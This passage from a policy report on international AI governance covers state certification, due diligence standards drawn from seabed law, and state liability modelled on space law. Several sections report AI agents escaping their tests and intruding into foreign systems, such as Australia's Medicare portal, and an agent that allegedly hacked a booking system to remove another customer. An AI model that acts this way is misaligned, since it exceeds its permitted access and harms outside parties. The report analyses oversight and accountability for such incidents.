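Trager and colleagues would use trade to provide the missing penalty for lax oversight. They propose an International AI Organization that sets minimum standards and certifies whole states. To be certified, a state must write the standards into its law and be able to enforce them. The proposal is modeled partly on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publicly lists those with weak controls. It covers only civilian AI and excludes state military and intelligence systems.

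In one version of the standards, a certified state would issue three kinds of licence:

- **For models** trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developer tells its national regulator in advance how it will train the model, with what data and on which hardware, and the developer or a third party assesses the risks.
- **For companies** that train with more than a set amount of computing power. They have to show good security and a record of compliance.
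- **For data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They account for every chip they buy, refuse unlicensed customers and report frontier training.

The first and third thresholds are consistent. At the per-chip speed assumed earlier for the 100,000-chip site, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP threshold is also low enough to cover the Chinese models that fall below the EU's threshold.

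The international body would deal with companies through their national regulators. This would keep foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets, which should make the arrangement easier for the United States and China to accept. A small state without expert staff could ask the international body to monitor its companies, but the state would impose any penalties itself.

Certified states would then restrict trade with uncertified ones. They would refuse AI products from those states, including goods whose supply chains involve such AI, and could also stop exporting chips and models to them. A state might have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate, so members would punish violators by default. This is a clever design because most treaties depend on someone finding the political will to punish a violator.

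This makes the bloc stronger while it holds together, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade. Suppose that in the game, ten equal markets each contribute 0.2 to the penalty of 2. If four leave, the remaining penalty of 1.2 still outweighs the gain from laxity. If a fifth leaves, the penalty falls to 1 and no longer outweighs that gain. If a single market supplied half the penalty, its departure alone could have the same effect.

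Similar arrangements work in other industries. The FAA checks whether foreign governments meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its government doesn't. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same standards. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 to 76 per cent, although it is hard to tell how much money laundering this prevented.

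### If the United States refused

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start their proposed organization and draw in others through trade. This would be hardest to achieve if the largest AI state stayed out.

The aviation precedent is not encouraging here, because the United States is one of that system's main enforcers. Airlines from countries that supervise them poorly lose access to American airports. In AI, the other members would have to exclude the United States itself, which has most of the leading developers, and a ban on exports to it would have little effect unless the countries that manufacture its chips joined in.

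The import ban would also hurt trade between members. Suppose a German carmaker's engineers write software with an American model. If the United States were uncertified, Japan would have to refuse the cars, and Germany would have to refuse Japanese goods made with the same model. Customs officers can't tell which model was used to write a piece of software, so they would depend on manufacturers' declarations. Members would soon ask for exemptions, and every exemption would reduce the penalty on the United States.

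The United States could also retaliate. In June 2026 it cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models with a single directive. A longer cutoff aimed at the certified states would deprive their companies of tools that competitors elsewhere still had. International trade law might not settle the dispute. Trager and colleagues think its safety and security exceptions would permit the certified states' restrictions, but the United States could invoke the security exception for its own.

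China would probably stay out too, unless the bloc could make lax oversight a net loss for the United States. The remaining members would have few frontier developers to supervise. Their certificates would still have some value, since host states such as the UAE would have to turn away unlicensed training, but American developers could move that training to the United States.

If the American government changes its mind, it could join a certification system more easily than the seabed treaty. The organization would not need a treaty to judge a country's laws, so the United States could earn a certificate by passing a licensing law, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. The proposal is therefore better suited to holding a willing United States and China to its standards, and then bringing in smaller states, than to forcing either power to join.

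### Market access set by middle powers

A newer proposal puts the condition on companies instead of their home states. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (October 2026) summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to act together. Developers would get access to these countries' combined markets only if they accepted testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to have a common plan ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

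A port can detain an unsafe ship without the consent of the state that registered it, and India could likewise refuse an unaudited model without US consent. The bloc would also avoid the problem of the German cars, because it would restrict only the model, not everything made with it.

Tests before release would come too late for an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal. To cover such cases, the bloc would have to make access depend on how a company runs its tests and how quickly it reports accidents, just as port inspectors check a ship's maintenance records as well as its hull. The auditors would need to see records held in California or Hangzhou, which the home government could forbid the company to share.

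The American government might also treat the conditions as a trade barrier. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A country that depends on exports to the United States may decide against stricter audits to avoid tariffs.

The middle powers would also have to trust each other, because each would be tempted to let its own businesses use the newest model while the others waited for the audit. A developer could encourage this by offering early access, or a large data centre, to the first country that dropped its conditions. Nauru's agreement with The Metals Company shows how attractive such an offer can be. The bloc could borrow a rule from the certification proposal and share its test results and facilities only with members that enforce the common conditions. Losing access to them would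 hurt countries that could not afford to test frontier models alone.

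## One due diligence standard for every licensing state

Governments can penalize a lax state only if they agree on what a careful state would do. International lawyers call that standard due diligence. Judges have worked it out in most detail for seabed mining, where the same standard applies to every sponsoring state, rich or poor.

### Laws, officials and enforcement

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a careful state can meet it even if a contractor breaks the rules, and a state that never checks its contractors breaches it even if nothing goes wrong.

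The Seabed Disputes Chamber took part of this standard from the *Pulp Mills* case, in which Argentina complained about factories that Uruguay had allowed on a shared river. The judges required states to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor public and private operators. For the seabed, the Chamber explained that a state needs laws because officials can't enforce all of a contractor's duties by administrative order or private agreement. The laws may require contractors to have sound finances and technical skill before the state sponsors them, and may set penalties for breaking the rules. The state must also keep the laws under review, because they may not stay adequate.

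Laws achieve little without officials to apply them. *Revisiting the “Responsibility to Ensure” (2023)*, a study of sponsoring states' legislation, describes the necessary administrative measures as a regulator with the power, staff and equipment to monitor and enforce. The Chamber left the details to each government, but its choices must be reasonable, made in good faith and not arbitrary.

The more dangerous the activity, the more care a state must take. Prospecting for minerals generally requires less care than exploration, and exploration less than mining. New scientific knowledge can also make old precautions inadequate. A state may not wait for proof of harm, and it fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" when the evidence is incomplete.

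For AI, a licensing state would have to supervise a test of an agent with internet access more closely than a small experiment on isolated chips. It would also have to tighten its conditions after an incident revealed a new danger, even if the treaty's members had not yet amended the rules.

The Chamber added several duties that leave governments less room for judgement. A sponsoring state must assist the Authority, apply precaution and follow best environmental practices. It must also give victims of pollution a way to claim compensation, and make sure that a contractor assesses the environmental impact of its work and can carry out the Authority's emergency orders. *Revisiting the “Responsibility to Ensure”* holds that these duties form a minimum checklist. An AI treaty could use a similar checklist.

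### The same duty for Nauru and Germany

Nauru prompted the 2011 opinion. Developing countries worried that sponsoring a contractor could expose them to damages they could not afford, and the Chamber considered whether they had lighter legal responsibilities than other sponsors. It decided that the general rules on responsibility apply equally to all sponsors, although the Convention favours developing states in other, specific ways, such as reserving mining areas for them and promising them training.

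The Chamber also reasoned that if poorer states had weaker obligations, companies from richer states could set up subsidiaries there, acquire the local nationality and obtain sponsorship in the hope of lighter regulation. It warned that the spread of such sponsoring states "of convenience" would endanger the uniform application of the highest environmental standards.

The standard is not entirely equal, because the precautionary duty may be stricter for developed states. The Authority's regulations take that duty from a 1992 declaration under which states act "according to their capabilities". How strict the duty is depends on the knowledge and technical ability a state actually has. The Chamber allowed no such variation for best environmental practices, and it said that developing states should receive the help they need to take part.

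Equal duties removed one reason for companies to look for a poorer sponsor but left others in place, and companies still choose convenient sponsors. Macchi (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Deep Seabed Mining*, points out that the reserved areas give companies from rich countries a reason to team up with developing states. The Canadian parent of NORI did so when it set up a subsidiary in Nauru. The Authority makes this easier by accepting local registration as proof of control.

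An AI treaty should avoid attaching privileges, such as lower fees or a reserved supply of chips, to licences from developing countries, because developers could obtain those privileges through subsidiaries there. Help for a poorer country should go to its regulator or its universities, regardless of who applies for licences there.

### What the climate opinions add

Two later opinions concern greenhouse gas emissions, many of which come from private companies. In the first, from May 2024, the full law of the sea tribunal advised on states' duties to protect the ocean. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), the standard of due diligence is "stringent" because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high, and it can be stricter still where pollution may reach other countries.

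The tribunal also described two duties that resemble what an AI licence would need. A state must monitor the effects of activities it has permitted. It must also conduct an impact assessment before any planned activity under its jurisdiction or control, "either public or private", that may cause substantial pollution. But on the seabed, the contractor writes the assessment and the state makes sure that it does. BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* lists the duty to regulate private actors among the important parts of the opinion.

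The International Court of Justice gave the second opinion in July 2025. It was unanimous, as only four earlier advisory opinions had been, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The court considered states' obligations concerning their own conduct and that of non-state actors "within their jurisdiction or effective control". A state may be responsible for failing to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private emissions, although the emissions are not its conduct. This duty is much like a seabed sponsor's, but it applies whether or not the state has sponsored anyone.

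Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts treat them as authoritative accounts of the law. Together, these two opinions make it hard to argue that due diligence is a weak standard or that a state can ignore private companies.

The climate opinions give less support to an equal standard. The tribunal accepted that how states carry out the duty can vary with their capabilities and resources. The International Court of Justice likewise tied due diligence under the Paris climate agreement to states' "common but differentiated responsibilities". Both approaches make sense for emissions, because every country produces them and poor countries can't replace their power stations quickly.

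Licensing AI developers is closer to sponsoring seabed miners. A state can refuse a licence it is unable to supervise, but a developer can look for a more lenient state, and one careless licence can put people everywhere at risk. These reasons favour the 2011 standard, which applies equally to all sponsoring states. *Revisiting the “Responsibility to Ensure”* offers a way to keep that standard while expecting more of capable states. Every sponsor must meet a minimum and should exceed it as far as its capabilities allow.

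### Whether states already owe this duty for AI

The seabed and climate duties rest on treaties and on customary rules about the environment. A general duty covering AI would mean that governments already had to supervise developers, even without a treaty.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Their argument has three steps:

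1. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a state from acting against a threat of grave and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law.
2. The right to life requires a state to protect people from threats as well as to avoid killing them itself.
3. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but generally accept that the chance is not zero. Since the harm would be so great, states must act now.

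The first step is the most open to dispute. In 2011 the Chamber found only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, though it treated precaution as part of a sponsor's due diligence. The third step relies on more than a non-zero chance of disaster, since almost any new technology carries one. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such surveys record opinions, but they are enough to meet the Chamber's test, which was whether the risk is plausible.

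The second step needs only a duty to protect a state's own population, because extinction would kill that population too. States disagree about how far they owe human rights duties to people abroad, and the United States reads the main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as protecting only people on its own territory. This disagreement would still matter for smaller harms that fall only on foreigners. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, so an argument based on that treaty would apply to only one of the two home states.

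The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups, makes a broader but more cautious claim. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it writes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let others develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. On this view, states should try to prevent or reduce harm to other governments and to foreign companies and individuals, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. Such a duty would cover incidents like those of 2026.

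However, governments disagree about whether such a duty exists in cyberspace. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. France, the Netherlands and Japan accept that this due diligence duty applies to cyber operations. The United States told a UN expert group in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation. UN members have agreed on a similar but voluntary norm for cyberspace. The United States, home to five of the nine frontier developers, therefore does not accept the rule that would most easily reach those five.

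The rules on dangerous activities don't fill this gap, though they contain much of what an AI treaty would need. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted them in 2001 as articles on preventing harm across borders. Under the articles, states must require prior authorization for a hazardous activity, have its risks assessed, and warn other countries of an emergency without delay. The articles also cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people describe the danger from AI.

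But the articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". Under the Commission's commentary, the harm must result from the activity's physical nature. Stockpiling weapons, for example, can count because the stock might explode or catch fire, but not because someone might later use the weapons in war. A fire at a data centre near a border would qualify. An agent that copied files from a foreign server probably would not. One that shut down a foreign power station would be a harder case, because the damage would be physical but would come from instructions sent over a network. The articles have also never become a treaty.

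Foreseeability is another problem because, as Just Security acknowledges, states usually answer for harm they could have foreseen, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Unpredictability becomes a weaker excuse with each incident, because a government can know that agents sometimes escape their tests without predicting which website an agent will enter.

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal shows how these doubts could together defeat a claim. If Australia claimed that the United States had failed in its general duty of care, the United States could deny that the duty existed. It could also argue that the damage was slight and not physical, and that nobody in the government knew of the test. Australia could reply that the June executive order on frontier models showed that officials knew about the cyber risk, but that would probably not be enough to win. Although a general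 duty is useful in diplomacy, affected states need a treaty that creates the duty expressly.

### A minimum list for AI

An AI treaty could follow the Chamber's approach by combining a general duty of due diligence with a short list of measures that every licensing state must take.

1. **Authorization above a threshold.** A developer needs a licence once the computing power it uses for AI, added up across all its sites, passes an agreed amount. The licence covers training, testing and internal use.
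2. **Independent audit.** An auditor approved by the regulator inspects the developer's records and test environments at least once a year. The report goes to the regulator as well as to the company.
3. **Incident reporting by a deadline.** The developer tells the licensing state within 72 hours of discovering that a model has entered someone else's system or escaped its controls, even if no damage is apparent. The licensing state warns any affected government within another 48 hours.
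4. **Power to halt a run.** The regulator can stop a training run or a test. The law lists the events that require it to do so, and the developer has to show in a drill that the stop works.

The 72-hour deadline matches New York's new law, and the other figures are suggestions. The threshold applies to the developer's total because developers could easily avoid a limit on each run or site by dividing the work. An annex could set the threshold and let the treaty's members revise it.

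Each measure has a rough seabed counterpart. Authorization corresponds to sponsorship, the audit partly to an impact assessment, and the power to halt to the Authority's power to issue emergency orders. The list goes further than the seabed regime on reporting, because how quickly the Authority learned of NORI's spill depended on NORI's own judgement that the spill was harmless.

The list leaves out any test of whether a model is safe, because governments can't yet agree on one. A state could therefore meet all four requirements and still license a dangerous system. The general duty has to remain alongside the list so that a government with good evidence of danger can't defend itself by showing that it met the requirements. Liability rules determine who pays when a developer causes harm even though its state was diligent.

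### A rich home state and a poorer host

Suppose a Californian developer rents 20,000 chips at a site in Kenya. At the speed and power use assumed earlier, the site would draw 30 megawatts and take about two weeks to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The people who direct the work are in California, so the United States is the lead state and issues the licence.

| Requirement | United States, as licensing state | Kenya, as host state |
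|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Pass a federal licensing law, since none exists | Forbid large sites to serve unlicensed developers |
| Audit | Give a regulator the audit reports that the White House accord sends to company boards | Admit the auditors and check the number of chips |
| Reporting | Set a national deadline, since only some US states have one | Make the site's owner report undeclared work |
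| Halt | Create a power to stop runs and tests, and try it out in advance | Be able to disconnect the site |

The United States would fail all four requirements today, even though its agencies probably have more relevant expertise than any other government's. An equal standard would therefore demand the most immediate change from a rich country. China's filing rules would also fall short, because they amount to authorization for public services but exempt internal testing. An auditor there might be independent of the developer but not of a government that wanted the developer to succeed. Foreign governments could suspect the same of an American auditor.

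Kenya's tasks are smaller because it does not have to judge the model. It needs a law, a register of large sites, a few trained inspectors and a working arrangement with the electricity company. It could borrow the inspectors from another member. Similarly, under the commentary to the 2001 prevention articles, poorer states can do less than states with highly developed institutions, but any government is expected to maintain a minimum level of vigilance.

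Kenya would have to do more if a company in Nairobi downloaded a published model and trained it further, using enough computing power to need a licence. Kenya would then be the licensing state and would have to meet every requirement on the list in full. If it had no qualified auditors, it could hire them abroad or use a pool run by the treaty's members. If it could do neither, it would have to refuse the licence.

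That result is hard on Kenya. The rule protects other countries but keeps some poorer states out of advanced AI development, while the United States can afford to build a regulator from nothing. An equal standard is fair only if the treaty also pays for help. In its climate opinion, ITLOS held that states must assist developing countries with expertise, training and technology. Adding 10 per cent to the roughly $130 million a year suggested earlier for supervising nine developers would provide about $13 million a year for shared auditors and training. This would not give Kenya a frontier AI industry, but it could remove the lack of inspectors as an obstacle to one.

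### Too vague to enforce

A government that has done little can always claim it did its best. Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, notes that the tribunal called the standard stringent without clarifying the term. General international law likewise requires an impact assessment for risky industrial projects but does not specify what it must contain.

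The minimum list removes much of the vagueness about the least a state must do. Another state can check whether a law requires a licence, and compare the date of an incident with the date of the warning. Above that minimum, governments would still argue over whether a licence had been wise. That uncertainty has some value, because a fixed code would soon be out of date and would show governments exactly how little they had to do.

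However, someone must settle disputes over whether a state has met the standard. A contractor, another state or the Authority can bring certain seabed disputes before the Chamber, but AI has no such court, and the United States and China would be reluctant to accept one. Without a court, enforcement would depend on what other governments were willing to say and do about a breach, and they would find it much easier to act when a state had no licensing law than when it had made a careless decision.

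### Rewarding paperwork

Macchi fears that seabed due diligence will become a box-ticking exercise. A contractor submits an environmental statement before certain tests, but there are no binding minimum requirements for judging it. The Authority's legal and technical commission reviews the statement for completeness and accuracy but cannot reject an inadequate one. It can decline to recommend including the statement in the contractor's programme, but the consequences of that are unclear. Under the draft rules for mining, contractors would also do much of their own monitoring.

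She warns that companies may end up deciding what compliance means, and borrows the word "managerialization" to describe this. It could happen mainly because the rules don't define unacceptable damage clearly enough to determine when mining must stop. The unused Antarctic minerals convention was more specific about which environmental changes would rule out mining. She proposes binding criteria for deciding whether mining can proceed or must stop, and a pause until science can supply them.

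The criticism applies to the minimum list too. A licence can be a formality, and a developer could produce an excellent safety report even though nobody had tested its alarms. The list therefore requires a drill, and the regulator should choose the date. Auditors should take their own samples of logs. The events that trigger a stop should not depend on the company's opinion of the danger. Suitable triggers include an agent contacting an unapproved system or a failure of the monitoring software.

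These measures would work best against frequent, limited accidents, since a regulator can learn from one and prevent the next. They are much less reassuring about the extinction risk that worries Druzin and colleagues, because a single failure would leave nobody to improve the rules. If strong evidence emerged that a particular project posed such a risk, a careful state would have to refuse the licence. Due diligence allows for this, but a government that wants its developers to win has a strong incentive to find the evidence insufficient.

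### No settled technical standard

A state that sponsors seabed activities can check its environmental law against the Authority's rules, which set the minimum. In shipping, a state's pollution rules must be at least as effective as the generally accepted international ones. An AI regulator has no comparable minimum standard. Developers test for dangerous abilities in different ways, the White House accord specifies no common method, and results can change with the tools and computing time a model is given.

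The lack of an agreed theory of AI safety is a serious problem for the content of audits and a smaller one for the other requirements. A regulator can enforce a 72-hour deadline, or check whether an order to stop a run stops it, without such a theory. For audits, the treaty could begin by requiring developers to publish their test methods and let auditors repeat the tests. A technical body could then turn the methods that worked into common rules.

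Seabed law also suggests how a standard can develop before everyone has formally agreed to it. The Authority's first regulations, on mineral nodules, mentioned only the best technology available to the contractor. Its later regulations, on another type of deposit, required best environmental practices. ITLOS interpreted the older regulations in light of the newer ones, so the higher standard applied to both.

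AI regulators could reason the same way. If OpenAI's real-time monitoring of its tests proves reliable, other developers will find it harder to call such monitoring impractical, and a government that licensed them without it would have to explain why.

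## State liability for harm done by private developers

A developer's model can do serious damage abroad even if the state supervised the developer carefully. Space and seabed law differ on whether the state should pay in such a case. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground however careful it was, but a sponsoring state pays nothing if it was careful.

### Damage on the ground and damage in orbit

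Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (Irish Treaty Series, 1972), launching states are "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so a claimant only has to show what the damage was and which object caused it. The launching state's only defence is to prove that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence, in which case it pays less or nothing. It loses that defence if its own activity broke international law.

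When one state's satellite hits another's in space, however, a launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. A plausible reason for the difference is that people on the ground can't protect themselves from a falling satellite, while satellite operators impose similar risks on each other. The fault rule has been hard to apply in practice. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, reports criticism that the convention sets no standard of care for judging fault. In 2009 a working American satellite and a defunct Russian one collided and were destroyed, and neither government filed a claim.

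Only states can claim under the convention, so an injured person needs a government willing to take up the case. A launching state owes its own citizens nothing under the convention. States present claims through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If a year of talks does not settle the claim, either side can call for a three-member Claims Commission. Its award is binding only if both states have agreed beforehand. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

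### A reactor over Canada

Li found that governments had made one formal claim under the convention by November 2024. It concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, which broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. Canadian teams searched for debris until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally. Canada's statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), sets out the cost of the work and how much of it Canada asked the Soviet Union to pay.

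| Phase of the search | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | C$12,048,239 | C$4,414,349 |
| April to October 1978 | C$1,921,905 | C$1,626,826 |
| Total | C$13,970,144 | C$6,041,175 |

The two totals differ, according to Schwartz and Berlin's *After the Fall* (1982), because Canada claimed only the extra costs of the search and left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. It also left out interest and American help worth about $3 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement", according to the protocol reproduced in UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981). That was half of the claim and about a fifth of the full cost. The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability.

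Strict liability helped, because the two governments didn't have to argue about whether Soviet engineers had been careless. Even so, more than three years passed between the crash of Cosmos 954 and the settlement, even though the facts were unusually simple. Soviet officials admitted that the satellite was theirs, and one fragment had Cyrillic letters on it. The Soviet government had built and launched the satellite itself, so the only test of the convention doesn't show how a government would respond if another country asked it to pay for a private company's accident.

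### Insurance first, then the government

The United States has prepared for that situation in its launch licences. A 1988 law requires launch companies to have insurance, or enough money of their own, to cover the largest loss to outsiders that the FAA considers realistic. The FAA excludes only losses with less than about a one in ten million chance of happening. The law caps the required coverage at $500 million.

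If an accident costs more than the company's insurance covers, the government can pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or about $4 billion today, if Congress approves the money. The company bears any loss above that. In a $3 billion accident, for example, a company with the maximum insurance would be covered for $500 million, and the government could pay the other $2.5 billion. The government does not cover a company's wilful misconduct.

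Launch companies pay no fee for this protection. Britain does more to pass the cost back, requiring satellite operators to indemnify the government for claims against it, usually up to €60 million.

FAA launch licences are a better precedent for AI than Cosmos 954, because they divide the cost of a private accident before it happens. But the FAA can calculate a launch's risks from the rocket's path, its fuel and the number of people below, while no regulator could say with similar confidence which AI accidents have a one in ten million chance of happening.

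### Who pays when a seabed contractor can't

On the seabed, the contractor is liable first, for the actual amount of the damage. The sponsoring state pays only for damage that its own failure caused. In its 2011 opinion, ITLOS held that the claimant has to prove the causal link and that judges can't presume it.

Suppose a contractor does $1 billion of damage and can pay only $100 million. The victims lose $900 million if the sponsoring state was diligent, or if it never inspected the contractor but an inspection would not have prevented the accident. Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the contractor could not. The Chamber found no basis for such a duty in the Convention on the Law of the Sea or in general international law, and suggested that the Seabed Authority consider a trust fund. In 2021 Mongabay reported that the Authority had proposed a fund but that it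 wasn't clear who would pay into it. The oceanographer Craig Smith said that restoring the areas affected by mining would probably cost more than the mining itself.

The ruling protected small sponsors such as Nauru and Tonga, which gain little from mining. Tonga had agreed to royalties of only $1.25 per ton of nodules. The United States and China, the home states of the nine frontier developers, are rich and gain tax revenue and military advantages from their AI companies. It is harder to justify protecting them by leaving the risk with victims in other countries.

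### Proving which model did it

Strict liability still requires the claimant to show what caused the damage. A claimant can compare satellite debris with public launch records, but an AI agent may leave no evidence except network traffic from rented servers. Australia might never have discovered the intrusion into its Medicare portal if OpenAI had not reported it. A developer that expected a large bill would have a reason not to report an intrusion.

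In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) points out that the opacity of AI systems puts claimants at a lasting disadvantage, and describes proposals to shift part of the burden of proof to developers. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior says courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Her example helps with fault but assumes the court knows whose car it was.

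An AI treaty would therefore need to require developers to keep logs linking each agent's actions to a model and a customer. If a claimant showed that a developer's model was probably involved and the logs were missing, the licensing state would have to prove that the model was not involved or pay compensation. This rule would give the state a reason to check that developers are keeping logs before any claim arises.

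Agents built by two developers might also cause harm together. The Liability Convention makes two launching states jointly liable if their satellites collide and harm a third country. They split the compensation according to fault, or equally if fault can't be established. These rules would work for AI with little change.

### Copied files and lost business

The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. An AI agent that copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may have suffered no damage under this definition. A company whose website is down for a week may lose sales even though none of its equipment is broken. According to Li, lawyers generally agree that the convention covers direct damage but disagree about indirect losses. The lost sales would probably be indirect losses.

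Canada's claim suggests one way to widen the definition of damage. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property even though no one was hurt and no building was hit. It claimed the cost of restoring the land. A government could similarly argue that a server it can no longer trust is unfit for use, and claim the cost of investigating and rebuilding it. Under Canada's method, Australia could have claimed for outside specialists and overtime after the Medicare breach, but not for ordinary salaries. However, the settlement gives no reasons, so it doesn't show that the Soviet Union accepted Canada's reading.

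A treaty could avoid the argument by listing the costs of investigation, repair and lost data as damage, along with financial losses above a minimum amount. The minimum matters because AI agents can cause many small harms. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer has grounds for complaint, but foreign ministries shouldn't have to handle it.

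The definition should also cover harm to residents of the licensing state, who should be able to seek compensation at least in that state's own courts. The Liability Convention excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals. Under a treaty with the same exclusion, Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation for the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because both companies are American.

### Customers, criminals and published weights

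A launching state can't escape absolute liability by showing that an outsider hijacked its satellite, because the only defence concerns the claimant's own conduct. This rule costs governments little because few people can hijack a satellite, but millions of people use AI models, and some use them to commit crimes. Under the same rule, the United States would have to pay for every fraud committed with an American model anywhere in the world.

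Responsibility for such harm is also divided. The developer trained the model, a cloud company may run it, another business may have built the agent, and a user gave it the task. A treaty could address this with two liability rules, as the convention does for ground and space. The licensing state would be strictly liable for what a model does while the developer is testing it or using it internally, because outsiders have no part in that work and the developer can stop it. For misuse by customers, the state would be liable only if it had licensed the developer without requiring reasonable safeguards. Under these rules, strict liability would apply to the incidents of 2026, because the developers were running the agents themselves.

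Liability is harder to assign when a developer publishes its model's weights, because other companies can build on them. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and gives patients wrong information. That company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is legally unsettled. If the developer's home state were strictly liable for every copy, no prudent government would let a developer publish weights. Banning publication might be reasonable for the most dangerous models, but governments should adopt such a ban openly and not as a side effect of a compensation rule.

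A better rule would make the licensing state liable for allowing publication if it had ignored evidence that the model was dangerous. The lead state for any altered version would be liable for the alteration. Some victims would still never find out whose copy had harmed them. Many countries have a fund, paid for by motorists, that compensates people hit by unidentified drivers, and a similar fund could compensate people harmed by untraceable copies.

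### A $500 billion accident

The largest losses would exceed what any company could pay. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, a developer's work carries a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm would be $5 billion a year, of which the developer would bear at most $500 million.

- The expected harm is 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion a year.
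- The developer's expected payment is 1 per cent of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion a year.
- Victims bear the other $4.5 billion.

Suppose a safety measure costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost. But it would save the developer only $0.25 billion, so a developer concerned only with money would not buy it. This is known as the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect more than a company has.

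If the licensing state is liable for the rest, the $4.5 billion moves from the victims to a government that can act to reduce it. The measure would save that government $2.25 billion a year, so the government would have a financial reason to make it a condition of the licence. Alternatively, the government could charge the developer a yearly fee of $4.5 billion and cut it to $2.25 billion if the developer adopted the measure. The developer would then save $2.5 billion in all by spending $1 billion. A flat fee would initially raise the same amount but would not reward the developer for adopting the measure.

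The weak point in this calculation is the 1 per cent figure, because there are no past disasters from which to estimate the chance. If the true chance were 0.1 per cent, the fair fee would be $450 million. The developer would argue for the lower estimate, and the government might accept it to keep the company competitive. Licence conditions are more useful than fees in this case, because a regulator can tell that a measure is worthwhile without knowing the exact risk.

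### Subsidies, refusals and irreversible harm

Tran questions whether governments should use public money to underwrite private technological risk, at least where the technology does not clearly provide a public good, as vaccines do. The concern is fair, but victims already bear that risk. In the example, people who may never have used the model bear $4.5 billion of expected losses each year for the developer's benefit. If states accepted liability without charging fees, taxpayers would provide that subsidy instead of victims. Charging developers full fees would end it. American launch companies receive free protection, which suggests that governments might not charge full fees, so a treaty should require them.

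The government would also need a way to recover what it paid after an accident. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law. The United States could then owe Australia money without any proof of fault, but have to prove negligence to get it back from the developer. An indemnity clause in the licence, like the British one for satellites, would avoid this. An EU directive that takes effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim for defective AI software, and California is suing OpenAI under existing state law, but neither makes one government liable to another.

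A more serious obstacle is that powerful states may refuse to accept this liability. The United States, the Soviet Union and later China all joined the Liability Convention, so none of them rejected strict state liability in principle. But joining exposed them to little risk, because satellites rarely hurt anyone on the ground and a government can decline to follow an award it has not agreed to treat as binding. AI accidents could be frequent or enormous, and the US Senate seems very unlikely to approve an unlimited promise to pay for them.

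Compensation is also useless after some disasters. If a model caused human extinction, nobody would be left to claim, so a government thinking only of its budget would expect to pay nothing. Liability therefore gives a state more reason to prevent a $500 billion accident than to prevent extinction. To prevent irreversible harm, states have to rely on their power to refuse licences and stop training runs. The same objection applies, though less strongly, to a disaster that leaves claimants but ruins those who would pay. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about half of what its economy now produces in a year, and no treaty could make a government pay that much quickly.

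### Caps, funds and shared bills

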